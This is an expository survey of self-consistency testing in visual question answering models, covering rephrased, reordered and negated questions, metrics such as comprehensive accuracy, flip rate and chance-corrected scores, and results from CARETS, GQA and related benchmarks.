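# Self-consistency in visual question answering: how models and people respond when questions are rephrased, reordered or negated

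## Visual question answering and what self-consistency means

Visual question answering (VQA) is the task of answering a natural-language question about an image. In *VQA*, Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015) set out the open-ended form of the task, in which people may ask anything about an image and the answer may be any short phrase. They intended it for uses such as helping visually impaired people. Some questions require only recognizing an object or a color ("What color is the cat?"), others require counting, and some require everyday knowledge, such as whether the pizza in the picture is vegetarian.

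A visual question answering model is self-consistent if its answers to logically related questions about the same image do not contradict each other, whether or not they are correct. If a model answers "red" when asked the color of a rose, but "no" when asked whether the rose is red, at least one answer must be wrong, and a reader can tell this without seeing the image. Researchers test for self-consistency by asking a model an original question and a changed version of it about the same image.

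### Models that choose an answer and models that write one

Research on consistency covers two different kinds of model. The older kind picks its answer from a fixed list. In *ViLBERT* (Lu, Batra and colleagues, 2019), an object detector first finds between 10 and 36 regions in the image. The regions and the words of the question then pass through two parallel streams of a neural network, which exchange information at several layers. A small classifier scores each of 3,129 possible answers, and the model gives the one with the highest score. *LXMERT* (Tan and Bansal, 2019) is similar and uses 36 objects per image. One stage of its training used a table of 9,500 candidate answers, which included the correct answer to roughly 90% of the questions in its three datasets.

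Current vision-language models (VLMs) take images and text as input and answer in free text. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) describes how one part of the system converts the image into numerical pieces called visual tokens, and a language model generates the answer conditioned on them. VQA is then one more instruction to follow, and the same model can reply with a word, a sentence or a page of reasoning.

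A trained classifier normally returns the same label every time for the same image and question, so if its answer changes between two versions of a question, the new wording caused the change. A tester can also compare two labels mechanically. With a VLM, the tester has to decide whether "a truck" and "it looks like a pickup" agree. Many VLMs also pick their words partly at random, so two runs of the identical question may differ, and the tester has to separate that noise from the effect of the wording. Scores from 2019-era classifiers are therefore a poor guide to what a 2026 VLM will do, even on the same questions.

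### Three changes to a question

Jimenez, Russakovsky and Narasimhan (2022), in *CARETS*, a suite of paired test questions, supply a clear example of each change that matters here.

The first is rewording, as when "What color is the bottle on the shelf, white or blue?" becomes "Does the color of the bottle on the shelf seem more white or blue?" The answer should stay the same if the rewording keeps the meaning. This pair doesn't quite do that, because "seem more" invites a comparison of shades. That could change the answer for a pale blue bottle, but not for most bottles.

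The second is reordering, where "Is the black vehicle a van or a truck?" becomes "Is the black vehicle a truck or a van?" The meaning is the same, so the answer should be too, even though its position among the options has changed. A model that habitually picks the first option will switch from "van" to "truck".

Negating a yes/no question should reverse the answer. If the answer to "Are there any apples in this picture?" is "yes", the answer to "Are there no apples in this picture?" should be "no". This assumes a literal reading, as a test must. In conversation, a person looking at a bowl of apples might well answer the negated question with "yes, there are", so negation is a less clear test of people's consistency than rephrasing or reordering.

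Jimenez and colleagues call rewording and reordering *invariance tests*, because the answer should stay the same. Negation is a *directional test*, because the answer should change in a known way. They took both terms from *Beyond Accuracy* (2020), in which Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues introduced CheckList, a method and software tool for testing text-only language models. CheckList draws on software engineering, and *Test It Before You Trust It* (2025) traces the invariance and directional tests to metamorphic testing, a technique for checking a program when the tester doesn't know the correct output. For example, a programmer may have no independent way to check the value a routine returns for the sine of an angle *x*, but can still check that it returns the same value for 180° − *x*. The tester checks a relation between two outputs, and a violation proves that there is a bug somewhere.

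Consistency tests for VQA are appealing largely for the same reason. Researchers don't need to label the image to detect that a model has called the same vehicle both a van and a truck.

### Consistent answers and correct answers

Take the van-or-truck pair and suppose that the vehicle is in fact a van. Four things can happen.

| Outcome | Answer to "a van or a truck?" | Answer to "a truck or a van?" | Correct answers | Self-consistent? |
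|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | van | van | 2 of 2 | Yes |
| Both wrong but consistent | truck | truck | 0 of 2 | Yes |
| First right only | van | truck | 1 of 2 | No |
| Second right only | truck | van | 1 of 2 | No |

The second row shows that consistency cannot stand in for correctness, because a model that mistakes the van for a truck both times is perfectly consistent. The last two rows show what accuracy alone misses. Suppose half the vehicles in a set of such pairs are vans and half are trucks. A model that always names the first option gets exactly one question right in every pair, so its accuracy is 50% and its self-consistency is zero. A model that always says "truck" also has an accuracy of 50%, but its self-consistency is 100%. Neither model uses the image, so the second model's perfect self-consistency makes it look better than it is.

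Directional tests catch some failures that invariance tests miss. A model that answers "yes" to everything passes any rewording test built from yes-or-no questions but fails every test that pairs "Are there any apples?" with "Are there no apples?". Averaging the two kinds of test into a single consistency score is therefore risky, because a model can do well on one for the same reason it does badly on the other.

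The four rows cover every case only when there are two possible answers and one of them is right. With three options, a model can give two different wrong answers, for instance by calling the van a bus and then a truck. With open questions, different answers can both be right. Agrawal and colleagues collected ten human answers to each question and gave full marks to any answer that at least three people had given, because "white", "tan" and "off-white" may all be fair descriptions of one object. A model could then say "white" to one wording and "tan" to another and get full marks both times, but fail a strict check for identical answers. Jimenez and colleagues avoided this by making the options in a question mutually exclusive, so no question offers both tan and beige.

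Work on current VLMs also treats accuracy and consistency as separate properties. *Be Consistent! Enhancing Robust Visual Reasoning in LVLMs with Consistency Constraints* (2026) describes a training method that combines a reward for the accuracy of each answer with a yes-or-no indicator of whether two solutions to logically equivalent questions about the same image agree. The use of both signals suggests that neither property guarantees the other. The method aims to raise accuracy while holding agreement at a level the developers choose.

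### How researchers came to ask related questions together

The early VQA benchmarks scored each question by itself, and a model could do well on them by guessing. Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) found in *Making the V in VQA Matter* that in the original VQA dataset, "tennis" was the correct answer to 41% of the questions beginning "What sport is", and "2" to 39% of those beginning "How many". Answering "yes" to every question beginning "Do you see a", without reading the rest of it or looking at the image, would score 87% on those questions. These patterns arose partly because people wrote the questions while looking at the images, so they tended to ask about a clock tower only when there was one.

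Goyal and colleagues responded by balancing the images. For each question, they had crowd workers look for a similar picture with a different answer, so that the question alone would no longer determine the answer. Models trained on the old data were less accurate on the new data. The accuracy of the 2016 VQA Challenge winner dropped from 60.4% to 54.2%, and that of a model that received only the question dropped from 48.2% to 41.4%.

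This helped, but models could still guess many answers from the question alone. Three years later Tan and Bansal reported that a question-only model reached 44.3% on the balanced dataset, against 72.5% for LXMERT. Because balancing holds the question fixed and changes the picture, it tests whether a model uses the picture, but not whether its answers to different questions about the same picture could all be true.

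Several groups took up that problem in 2019. For *GQA*, Hudson and Manning (2019) generated 22 million questions about 113,000 photographs from scene graphs, which are hand-made lists of the objects in an image with their attributes and relations. Each question came with a small program representing its meaning, which the researchers used to work out which other questions a given answer settles. For example, a model that identifies an apple as red should not then call it green. Their consistency score is a model's accuracy on the questions that its correct answers settle. People scored 98.4% and the best model 81.6%.

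Hudson and Manning argued that a consistency score is harder to inflate by educated guessing than accuracy is. Their results give that only modest support. The question-only model, which did not see the pictures, still scored 68.7% on consistency, about 13 points behind the best model. The gap between the same two models on accuracy was also about 13 points (41.1% against 54.1%).

Ribeiro, Guestrin and Singh (2019), in *Are Red Roses Red?*, started instead from questions that people had written, and used grammatical rules to derive yes-or-no questions from each question and its answer. For example, if the answer to "What room is this?" is "bathroom", then this is a bathroom, there is a bathroom in the picture, and this is not a kitchen. To check the derived questions, they showed crowd workers the original question and answer without the image. The workers answered 99% of the derived questions,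 and 97% of those answers were correct, which suggests that the logic holds without the picture.

Models did much worse. One correctly counted one bird in a photograph, but then answered "no" when asked whether there was one bird, "yes" when asked whether there were two, and "no" when asked whether there were any. Ribeiro and colleagues tested three VQA models, and their average consistency was between 72.5% and 75.0%. More accurate models were not always more consistent, as one model was three points more accurate than another but no more consistent.

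The models were least consistent about numbers. After a model had correctly answered a counting question, Ribeiro and colleagues asked it whether the count was one higher. The three models got this right between 22% and 35% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They suggested a plausible cause in the training data, where numbers appeared in 12.3% of the answers but only 0.3% of the questions, so the models had learned to produce numbers but had rarely had to interpret them. Accuracy figures would not have revealed this specific, fixable defect.

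Two other datasets from that period had similar aims. *Sunny and Dark Outside?!* (Ray, Sikka and colleagues) introduced sets of logically consistent questions and answers, each about a single fact in an image, such as the color of a balloon. *Cycle-Consistency for Robust Visual Question Answering* (Shah, Chen and colleagues, 2019) introduced VQA-Rephrasings, in which people reworded each of about 40,000 questions three times.

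Most of these early scores tie consistency to correctness. Hudson and Manning, like Ribeiro and colleagues, counted only follow-ups to questions the model had already answered correctly, and Shah and colleagues gave credit only when all answers in a group were right. A model that gives the same wrong answer twice, as in the second row of the table above, gets no credit under any of the three. Comparing a "consistency" figure from 2019 with a later one therefore requires checking which definition each one uses.

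CARETS, in 2022, reported self-consistency separately from correctness. Jimenez and colleagues counted the answers to a pair of questions as self-consistent if they stood in the expected relation, even if both were wrong. Their test suite covers rewording, reordering and negation, along with three other changes: replacing a word with a broader or narrower one, swapping an adjective for its opposite, and obscuring the irrelevant parts of the image. They ran six models on it, including ViLBERT and LXMERT, and paid crowd workers to answer a sample of the same question pairs.

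## How consistency is scored

Jimenez and colleagues calculate three scores for each model from the same set of answers. The test has K question pairs. In each pair, a₁ is the correct answer to the original question and a₂ is the correct answer to the changed one, while â₁ and â₂ are the model's answers. 1(…) equals 1 if the statement in parentheses is true and 0 if it is false, and Σ is the sum over all K pairs.

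Accuracy = (1/2K) × Σ ( 1(â₁ = a₁) + 1(â₂ = a₂) )

Self-consistency = (1/K) × Σ 1(â₁ = â₂) on invariance tests, or (1/K) × Σ 1(â₁ ≠ â₂) on directional tests

Comprehensive accuracy = (1/K) × Σ 1(â₁ = a₁ and â₂ = a₂)

Accuracy is the share of the 2K questions the model answered correctly, and comprehensive accuracy is the share of pairs in which it answered both correctly. Of the three formulas, only the one for self-consistency doesn't include the correct answers a₁ and a₂.

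### How the three scores are related

The three scores are not independent. Let b be the share of pairs in which both answers are right, w the share in which both are wrong, and m the share in which exactly one is right. Accuracy equals b + m/2, because a pair with one right answer contributes half as much as a pair with two. Comprehensive accuracy is b. So on any test,

comprehensive accuracy = accuracy − m/2.

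If "yes" and "no" are the only possible answers, a pair is consistent exactly when both answers are right or both are wrong. The inconsistent pairs are then the ones with exactly one right answer, so m = 1 − self-consistency, and

comprehensive accuracy = accuracy − (1 − self-consistency)/2.

The CARETS results for BAN (Bilinear Attention Network, a 2018 model that picks from a fixed list of answers) can be used to check the identity. On 10,000 negation pairs, BAN's accuracy was 50.10% and its self-consistency was 19.30%, so its comprehensive accuracy should be 50.10 − (100 − 19.30)/2 = 9.75%. Jimenez and colleagues report 9.73%.

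For yes/no pairs, any two of the scores determine the third. The identity also limits how inconsistent an accurate model can be. Since b and w cannot be negative, self-consistency is at least |2 × accuracy − 1|. A model with 95% accuracy must be at least 90% consistent, while a model with 50% accuracy can have any consistency from 0% to 100%. Consistency on yes/no pairs is therefore most informative for models whose accuracy is near chance, and adds little for models that are almost always right.

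With more than two possible answers the identity fails, because a model can give two different wrong answers to a pair. Such a pair is inconsistent but contains no right answer, so the identity subtracts too much and predicts too low a comprehensive accuracy. In the CARETS reordering test, 9,412 of the 14,412 pairs require a choice among two or three named options. LXMERT had 63.26% accuracy and 71.02% self-consistency on this test, from which the identity predicts a comprehensive accuracy of 48.8%. The reported figure is 51.0%. Doubling the difference shows that LXMERT gave two different wrong answers to about 4.5% of the pairs. For the weakest of the six models, a small network without pretraining, the same calculation gives about 15.5%.

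The identity can also fail on yes/no questions if the model doesn't answer yes or no. For LXMERT on negation, the identity predicts 16.4%, but the reported figure is 17.0%. A likely cause is that LXMERT sometimes answered questions such as "Is there a cat or a dog?" by picking one. In the reordering test, 9% of its answers to yes/no questions containing "or" were something other than yes or no. If it answers "dog" to both the original and the negated question, the pair is inconsistent and both answers are wrong.

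### Noise and systematic error

A model could score 50% on negated pairs by guessing every answer at random, or by identifying everything in the picture correctly but ignoring the word "no".

| Model | Accuracy | Self-consistency | Both answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flips a coin | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Ignores "no" | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| BAN on CARETS negation pairs | 50.1% | 19.3% | 9.7% |

When each pair consists of a yes/no question and its negation, a model that answers by coin flip gets, on average, both answers right in a quarter of the pairs and both wrong in another quarter, so half its pairs are consistent. A model that always gives the same answer to a question and its negation is right exactly once in every pair, so none of its pairs are consistent.

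Random errors push self-consistency toward 50%, but cannot push it far below that in a large test. With 10,000 pairs, a model that answered yes or no at random would almost always score between 49% and 51%. BAN's score of 19.3% is therefore evidence of a systematic error. It gave the same answer to a question and its opposite in about four out of five pairs.

In the remaining fifth of the pairs, BAN did reverse its answer, but it was about as likely to get both questions wrong (9.6% of all pairs, by subtraction) as both right (9.7%). This doesn't suggest much understanding of negation either.

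### Correcting for chance

The 50% baseline assumes a model that guesses at random, but BAN answered 64.64% of the original questions correctly and only 35.57% of the negated ones. Two wrong answers count as consistent, just as two right ones do. If BAN's errors on the two questions were independent, it would get both right with probability 0.6464 × 0.3557 = 0.230 and both wrong with probability 0.3536 × 0.6443 = 0.228, for an expected self-consistency of about 46%. BAN scored less than half of that, even though a blurry picture or an obscure object should make both answers wrong together and so raise its consistency above this baseline.

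A model's bias toward one answer can also raise the baseline. If a model ignores the image and says "yes" at random 80% of the time, its answers to two wordings of a yes/no question will agree 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. A rewording score of 68% could therefore reflect only this bias.

Schmalfuss, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *PARC*, made a correction for chance part of the scores themselves. They tested 22 VLMs on seven multiple-choice datasets, with 11 kinds of change to the question or the image. Their concern was that a change can make a question easier to guess. Given a picture of a red pen and the options pen, notebook and cup, "Which object is red?" has one correct answer, while "Which object is not red?" has two. A guesser scores 33% on the original and 67% on the negated version. If s is the raw score and r is the score expected from random guessing, the rescaled score is

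(s − r)/(1 − r) if s is at least r, and (s − r)/r if s is below r.

The rescaled score is 1 for a perfect model, 0 for one that guesses and −1 for the worst possible model. Suppose a model answers 50% of the original pen-type questions correctly and 60% of the negated ones. It seems better at the negated questions, but it scores 0.25 on the originals and −0.10 on the negated ones, and the negative score means it did worse than guessing.

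MMBench, one of the seven datasets, has 3.7 options per question on average, and models seemed more accurate on its negated questions than on the originals. Rescaling to account for guessing reversed the order, which then matched the results on NYU-Depth V2, where every question has two options and guessing succeeds half the time on both versions.

Consistency also needs to be rescaled to account for guessing. A model that guesses among four options gives the same answer to two wordings of a question 25% of the time, and different answers to a question and its negation 75% of the time. A raw consistency of 75% is therefore respectable for rewording (0.67 after rescaling) but no better than guessing for negation (0). BAN's 19.3% becomes −0.61 after rescaling. Some averages in *PARC* are also negative. Its 22 models had a mean rescaled consistency of −0.34, equivalent to a raw consistency of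 33%, on NYU-Depth V2 questions in which a word was replaced with its opposite.

The correction is based on a guesser with no preferences, so it can miss consistency that comes from a fixed preference. For example, a model that always picks the first option still has perfect consistency on reworded questions after rescaling.

Schmalfuss and colleagues also propose a reliability score that combines accuracy with certainty. Certainty is 1 when the model's probabilities leave only one option likely, and 0 when every option remains likely. On two-option datasets, reliability is (2 × accuracy − 1) × certainty. Neither factor can exceed 1, so a reliability of 0.3 guarantees a certainty of at least 0.3 and an accuracy of at least 0.65, where guessing would give 0.5. Reliability doesn't compare a model's answers to two versions of a question, so it can't replace consistency, although models that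 scored well on one tended to score well on the other.

### More than two versions of a question

With several rewordings of each question, there are more ways to add up the results. Shah and colleagues had four wordings per question in VQA-Rephrasings, the original and three others. Their consensus score, CS(k), takes every possible subset of k wordings and reports the share of subsets in which all k answers are correct. If a model gets r of the n wordings right, its score on that question is

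CS(k) = (number of ways to choose k from r) / (number of ways to choose k from n).

A model that gets three of four wordings right scores 3/4 at k = 1, 3/6 at k = 2, 1/4 at k = 3 and 0 at k = 4. CS(1) is ordinary accuracy averaged over the wordings, and the score becomes stricter as k rises. For a group of two questions, CS(2) is comprehensive accuracy. How much the score drops as k rises depends on whether a model's errors fall on the same questions. MUTAN, one of the models tested, fell from 56.7% at k = 1 to 32.8% at k = 4. If its errors had been independent across wordings, it would have fallen to about 10%.

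The consensus score counts an answer as correct if its VQA accuracy is above zero, which requires matching only one of the ten people's answers to the original question. Different answers, such as "white" and "tan", can therefore both count as correct, so despite its name the score doesn't measure whether the answers agree.

Flip rate, which is closely related to self-consistency, is the share of questions for which the model's answer changes under at least one rewording or reordering. With a single changed version of each question, it equals 1 minus self-consistency on an invariance test. With more versions it can be higher, because one changed answer is enough to count the question as flipped. If one of a question's five rewordings changes the answer, the question adds a full flip to the flip rate, but only one disagreement in five to a score that compares each rewording with the original.

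In *PSF-Med* (2026), a study of rewording in medical VLMs, MedGemma-4B's flip rate on chest X-ray questions was 12.4% for questions with three rewordings, 15.1% for those with four and 18.2% for those with five. The share of individual question-rewording pairs with different answers was stable at 4.8%. The three groups contained different questions, which might account for part of the rise, but most of it follows from the definition of flip rate, because each extra rewording gives the answer another chance to change. If every rewording had an independent 4.8% chance of changing the answer, the flip rates would be 13.7%, 17.9% and 21.8%. The actual rates are a little lower, which suggests that the changes cluster on a minority of unstable questions. Flip rates from two studies are comparable only if both used the same number of rewordings per question.

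*Stable Scores, Unstable Answers* (2026) uses flip rate for multiple-choice questions about videos, with ten orderings of the options. It tracks the content of the chosen option rather than its letter, because if "van" moves from A to B, a model that keeps choosing the van will change its letter, and a model that keeps choosing A will change its answer. The paper also reports the "swing", the highest accuracy over the ten orderings minus the lowest. Flip rate and swing can differ widely. Suppose a model answers questions 1 to 60 out of 100 correctly under one ordering, and questions 21 to 80 under another. Its accuracy is 60% both times, so the swing between them is zero, yet at least 40 answers have changed.

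Using ten versions of each question also raises the flip rate expected from guessing. Someone guessing among four options would give the same answer to all ten orderings about once in 262,000 questions, so their flip rate would be practically 100%. A flip rate of 50% therefore shows a good deal of stability with ten orderings of four options, although it would match pure guessing with a single reordering of a two-option question.

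Researchers don't all use these names the same way. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), which deals with text-only questions, defines the "non-determinism rate" as the share of questions that get at least two distinct answers, although different wordings may have caused the differences. Its "prediction flip rate" measures how often a question answered correctly in its original wording is answered incorrectly by the majority vote over its rewordings, or the reverse. Its mismatch rate measures how often the original answer differs from the majority vote. If a model answers "yes" to the original question and "yes", "yes" and "no" to three rewordings, that question counts toward the non-determinism rate but not the mismatch rate.

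### Scores that depend on a correct answer

The answer to one question can imply the answers to others that are not rewordings of it. If there is a red apple to the left of the white plate, then there is a red fruit to the left of the plate, and the plate is to the right of the apple. Hudson and Manning's GQA consistency score covers such implications, but only those that follow from questions the model answered correctly.

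The weakness of this score is that a model's correct answers determine which questions it is tested on. A poor model is right mostly on easy questions, which tend to have easy implications. In the GQA results, a baseline that saw only the images, and so could give only one answer per image, had an accuracy of 17.8% but a consistency score of 62.4%. This is probably because a model that always says "yes" will, when that is correct, often be correct on the implied questions as well.

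*VisualFLIP* (2026) uses a similar condition for a different purpose. Its pairs keep the question fixed and edit the picture so that the correct answer changes. Among pairs in which the model got at least one answer right, the collapse rate is the share in which it gave the same answer to both pictures. Leaving out the pairs with no right answer separates a failure to update from an inability to do the task. On yes/no pairs, the collapse rate is m/(b + m). The coin-flipper from the earlier table would have a rate of 67%, and BAN's negation scores would give 89%.

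Tascon-Morales, Márquez-Neila and Sznitman (2023), in *Logical Implications for Visual Question Answering Consistency*, based their score directly on logic. They treat a question and its answer together as a statement. "What is the color of the horse?" with the answer "white" becomes "the horse is white", which implies that the horse is not brown. A model is inconsistent if it accepts the first statement and rejects the second. Their consistency ratio is

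c = 1 − (number of violated implications) / (number of implications in the test set).

This definition covers both rewordings, which imply each other, and one-way implications. It is a good definition because it doesn't assume that every related pair has the same relation, but it is less satisfying in practice. The statements come from the dataset's correct answers, so the ratio counts a violation only when the model answers the implying question correctly and the implied one incorrectly. If the horse is white and the model calls it black, then says "yes" when asked whether it is brown, the model has contradicted itself, but the ratio counts no violation. A model that got every question wrong would score 100%. Hudson and Manning's score avoids this because it uses only questions that the model answered correctly.

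Computing the ratio also requires knowing the implications, which most datasets don't list. For one of their two datasets, Tascon-Morales and colleagues annotated 2,000 pairs by hand and trained a language model to label the rest. The model was right on about 79% of held-out examples, so some of the violations counted using its labels are probably spurious.

A consistency score can easily rise even if the model hasn't improved. In one experiment, LXMERT started with an accuracy of 75.1% and a consistency of 76.2%. The researchers then reversed the second answer in each inconsistent pair, which raised consistency to 87.6% but lowered accuracy to 65.8%. A contradiction between two yes/no answers means that at least one is wrong, but it doesn't show which, and reversing the correct one makes the pair consistent but leaves both answers wrong.

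### Comparing free-text answers

All these formulas need a way to decide whether two answers agree. Schmalfuss and colleagues avoided the problem by using only multiple-choice questions. They note that scoring free-text answers would require another language model, which would add its own noise and bias.

Exact matching is the simplest method for free text, but it tends to understate consistency, especially for models that write long answers, because it treats answers like "a truck" and "pickup truck" as a disagreement. A more forgiving method checks whether the reply contains the correct answer. *MM-R3* (Chou, Chandhok and colleagues, 2024) used this method to measure accuracy, ignoring capitalization. Taken literally, the rule would accept "woman" when the correct answer is "man", because "woman" contains "man", and would reject "baseball player" when the correct answer is "person".

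Chou and colleagues count two answers as consistent if their similarity exceeds 0.7. A language model converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two lists. For the answers "columbia", "north face" and "no", the pairwise similarities were 0.27, 0.14 and 0.24, so the consistency was zero, as it should be. The researchers also report the average similarity without a threshold.

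The threshold can count different answers as consistent and equivalent answers as inconsistent. One question in *MM-R3* asks for the name of a park. A model that answered "park", "Central park" and "Stanley park" to three wordings was scored as 100% consistent. Another model said "Waterfront Park" once and "Stanley Park" twice, and those two names fell just short of the threshold, at about 0.66 judging by the reported average. Both models named two different parks, so there was no reason to treat them differently. GPT-4V replied to two of the wordings that it didn't know, but it phrased this differently each time and its consistency was scored as zero.

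Long answers can also distort similarity scores by repeating part of the question. In a task about hidden objects, models often began with phrases like "the masked region is…", which made their answers look alike whatever object they named, so Chou and colleagues deleted such phrases before comparing. Negation is probably the hardest case for this method, since two sentences that differ only by a "not" share their subject and nearly all their words. The threshold also has no obvious chance level. It is easy to calculate how often guesses among four options would agree, but nobody can say in advance how often two arbitrary replies to a question about parks will exceed 0.7.

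### Randomness and sensitivity to wording

To separate a VLM's randomness from the effect of the wording, a tester has to ask the identical question more than once.

Suppose a model answers "yes" to one wording of a yes/no question with probability 0.9 and to another with probability 0.6. Two runs of the first wording will agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), and two runs of the second will agree 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), for an average of 67%. One run of each will agree 58% of the time (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4). The 9-point drop from 67% to 58% is the effect of the wording, and the 33-point shortfall from 100% to 67% is noise. A tester who ran each wording only once would see 42% disagreement and might attribute all of it to the wording. In general, the drop equals half the sum of the squared differences between the two sets of answer probabilities, so it is zero only if the model answers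 both wordings in the same proportions.

Chou and colleagues asked each model the identical question four times to measure how much its answers varied without any rewording. The VLM mPLUG-Owl2 was 36.7% consistent across rewordings but only 58.6% consistent when the question didn't change, so rewording explained only part of its inconsistency. This variation depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into the choice of words. Raising it from 0.2 to 1 lowered the same model's consistency across rewordings from 48.6% to 30.7%, so a VLM's consistency score means little if the temperature isn't reported.

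At a temperature of 0, a model should give the same answer every time, so any change must come from the wording. But a changed answer doesn't show how large the effect was. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses a finer measure for yes/no questions, the margin, which is the logarithm of the probability of "yes" minus the logarithm of the probability of "no". The score is the average difference in margin between the original question and its rewordings. If a rewording moves the probability of "yes" from 0.51 to 0.49, the answer changes but the margin moves by only 0.08. If it moves the probability from 0.95 to 0.55, the answer stays "yes" while the margin moves by 2.7. Flip rate would count only the first of these shifts, though the second is much larger. Calculating the margin requires access to the model's probabilities,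 which a tester may not have for a commercial model. Repeated sampling is then the best available substitute.

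## Question pairs generated from annotated images

Measuring accuracy and comprehensive accuracy requires correct answers, which are slow to collect by hand. For CARETS, Jimenez and colleagues instead generated the questions and their answers from the scene graphs that Hudson and Manning had used for GQA.

### How CARETS builds a pair

The program starts with a photograph from GQA's validation set, which is held back from training, and reads its scene graph. It then picks one of nearly 200 sentence templates and fills in the blanks from the graph. If the graph lists apples, for example, the program can generate the question "Are there any apples in this picture?" with the answer "yes".

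If the program asked only about objects in the graph, nearly every answer would be "yes", so it also needs objects that are not in the graph. Jimenez and colleagues had the program sample plausible ones. For a photograph of a laid table, a model could answer "Are there any elephants?" without the image, but it would have to look to answer "Are there any forks?" The program then filters out bad candidates, such as overlapping options.

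The program then makes the second question of the pair. To reword, it fills another template of the same type with the same contents. To reorder, it swaps the two objects in a yes/no question, so that "a cat or a dog" becomes "a dog or a cat", or it swaps the options in a question that lists them. To negate, it uses templates that come in pairs, one plain and one negated, and fills both with the same object.

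The answers in such a pair are related by logic. On a literal reading, "Are there any forks?" and "Are there no forks?" have opposite answers whatever the photograph shows. If the scene graph is wrong about the forks, both recorded answers are wrong, but they are still opposites.

Other generated pairs lack this protection. Bitton, Stanovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Generation of Contrast Sets from Scene Graphs*, also used GQA's scene graphs, but changed one element of an existing question so that its answer would change. "Is there a fence near the puddle?" (yes) became "Is there a wall near the puddle?" (no). If the graph's annotator overlooked a wall there, the second answer is wrong, and a model that correctly answers "yes" fails the test.

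CARETS contains over 190,000 pairs about 10,696 photographs. About two thirds of the pairs, roughly 131,000, test a change to the image instead of the question. They take 26,272 questions and obscure the irrelevant parts of each image in five ways. The reordering test has 14,412 pairs and the negation test has 10,000. The remaining 38,000 or so belong to the rewording test and two tests that replace a word with a broader, narrower or opposite one. An average over all pairs would therefore be a poor measure of consistency under rewording, reordering or negation, so the scores for each test have to be read separately.

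### What six older models did

Jimenez and colleagues presented CARETS at a conference in May 2022 and tested six models on it, all now outdated. The models ranged from a small network without pretraining, through BAN, to ViLBERT and LXMERT. The table shows the lowest and highest self-consistency among the six.

| Change to the question | Answers should | Lowest self-consistency | Highest self-consistency |
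|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording | agree | 68.9% | 86.4% |
| Reordering | agree | 58.6% | 71.0% |
| Negation | differ | 17.9% | 28.1% |

Rewording was the easiest of the three changes, but even the most consistent model gave different answers to about one in seven reworded pairs. Reordering was harder, and the weakest model scored 58.6%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing at random between two answers.

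On negation, all six models got both answers in a pair right far less often than the 25% expected from random guessing. LXMERT did best, as it did on reordering, but it got both right in only 17.0% of the pairs. Its 52.3% accuracy on negation is the average of 76.08% on the original questions and 28.55% on the negated ones. A model that ignored the word "no" would give the same answer to both questions, so it would be right about the negated question exactly when it was wrong about the original. With LXMERT's accuracy on the originals, such a model would get 23.92% of the negated questions right, less than five points below LXMERT's score.

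The same calculation for BAN gives 35.36%, and its actual accuracy on negated questions was 35.57%, about what it would be if negation had no effect on its answers. LXMERT did respond somewhat to negation. Its answer changed in 28.1% of pairs, and both answers were correct in about three-fifths of those, compared with about half for BAN.

The models also did much better on questions that join two objects with "and" than with "or". The results table gives scores of 78% and 56%, while the text of the paper gives 81% and 62%, so the exact figures are uncertain but the gap is about 20 points either way. LXMERT sometimes answered questions like "Is there a cat or a dog?" by naming an animal, but this explains only part of the gap, since it happened on just 9% of such questions. Bitton and colleagues found a similar weakness. LXMERT correctly answered 95% of GQA's own questions of the form "Do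 you see X or Y?", but only 65% after Bitton and colleagues replaced one of the objects so that the answer changed.

Self-consistency was 89.3% on yes/no questions and 69.7% on questions that list the options. A gap remains after rescaling for chance. If every question that lists options had three, the rescaled scores would be 0.79 and 0.55. The models were also sensitive to how many options a question listed. This is worrying in a classifier that chooses from thousands of answers regardless of the question, because an extra option should matter only if it fits the picture better.

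### Retraining on template questions

To fix this failure, Jimenez and colleagues added 95,000 template questions to LXMERT's training data and retrained the model. Its self-consistency on negation rose from 28.1% to 90.5%, while its accuracy on GQA stayed the same.

A model that mostly ignored negation and a model that mostly respected it had the same GQA accuracy, so GQA accuracy must depend very little on how a model handles negation. Someone choosing between them by GQA score alone would have had no reason to prefer either.

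A method from text-only research helps interpret the first half. In *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019) took models that failed a special test and trained them a little further on examples from it. They distinguished three outcomes. If the model then passes the test and still does well on its original task, the failure probably came from a gap in the original training data. If nothing improves, the weakness probably lies in the model. If the model gets worse at its original task, the two sets of examples conflict, perhaps because one contains a pattern that makes its answers easy to guess.

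LXMERT's result matches the first outcome, which suggests that the model could represent the difference between a question and its negation but had lacked examples that made it do so. The comparison is loose, though, because Liu and colleagues used very few examples. In one of their tests, 100 examples closed over 90% of the gap. Jimenez and colleagues added 95,000 examples to GQA's training set of about 943,000 questions, and a model can learn a good deal that is specific to the templates from that many.

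Liu and colleagues also showed that a model can pass a test without acquiring the skill the test is named after. One of their tests was meant to measure reasoning about numbers, and a model closed the whole performance gap after training on 100 examples. It is unlikely to have learned arithmetic from so few. Three simple rules were enough to get more than 80% of the answers right, partly because nearly all sentences containing "more than" or "less than" had the same label. Their "negation" test was even narrower, since it only added "and false is not true" to the end of a sentence, and a model could pass by learning to ignore the phrase.

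The same concern applies to CARETS. A model could handle every negation pair by reversing its answer whenever the question contains "no" or "not". This rule works for "Are there no apples in this picture?" but fails for "Is the man with no hat standing?", where "no hat" only identifies the man. LXMERT might have learned something close to this rule, and a high score on paired templates wouldn't show whether it had.

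Bitton and colleagues ran a comparable experiment, adding 80,000 changed questions to GQA's training data. LXMERT's accuracy on their changed test questions rose from 67.2% to 77.2%, while its accuracy on the original versions slipped from 83.9% to 82.6%. MAC, an older model, went from 51.5% to 68.4% on the changed questions. The kind of example mattered more than the quantity, since the results were very similar when they removed the same number of original questions to keep the training set the same size. But their training and test questions came from the same six templates, so we can't tell from this experiment either whether the models understood the questions better or had only become familiar with the templates.

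According to *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (2026), all existing methods for teaching negation to CLIP, a widely used model that matches images to captions, train it on synthetic captions containing negation. One of the resulting models, Con-CLIP, collapsed completely when it had to search for images with a negated query, which led the researchers to doubt the metric its developers had used to evaluate it. Training on synthetic negation can evidently produce a model that appears to handle negation on one test but fails on another.

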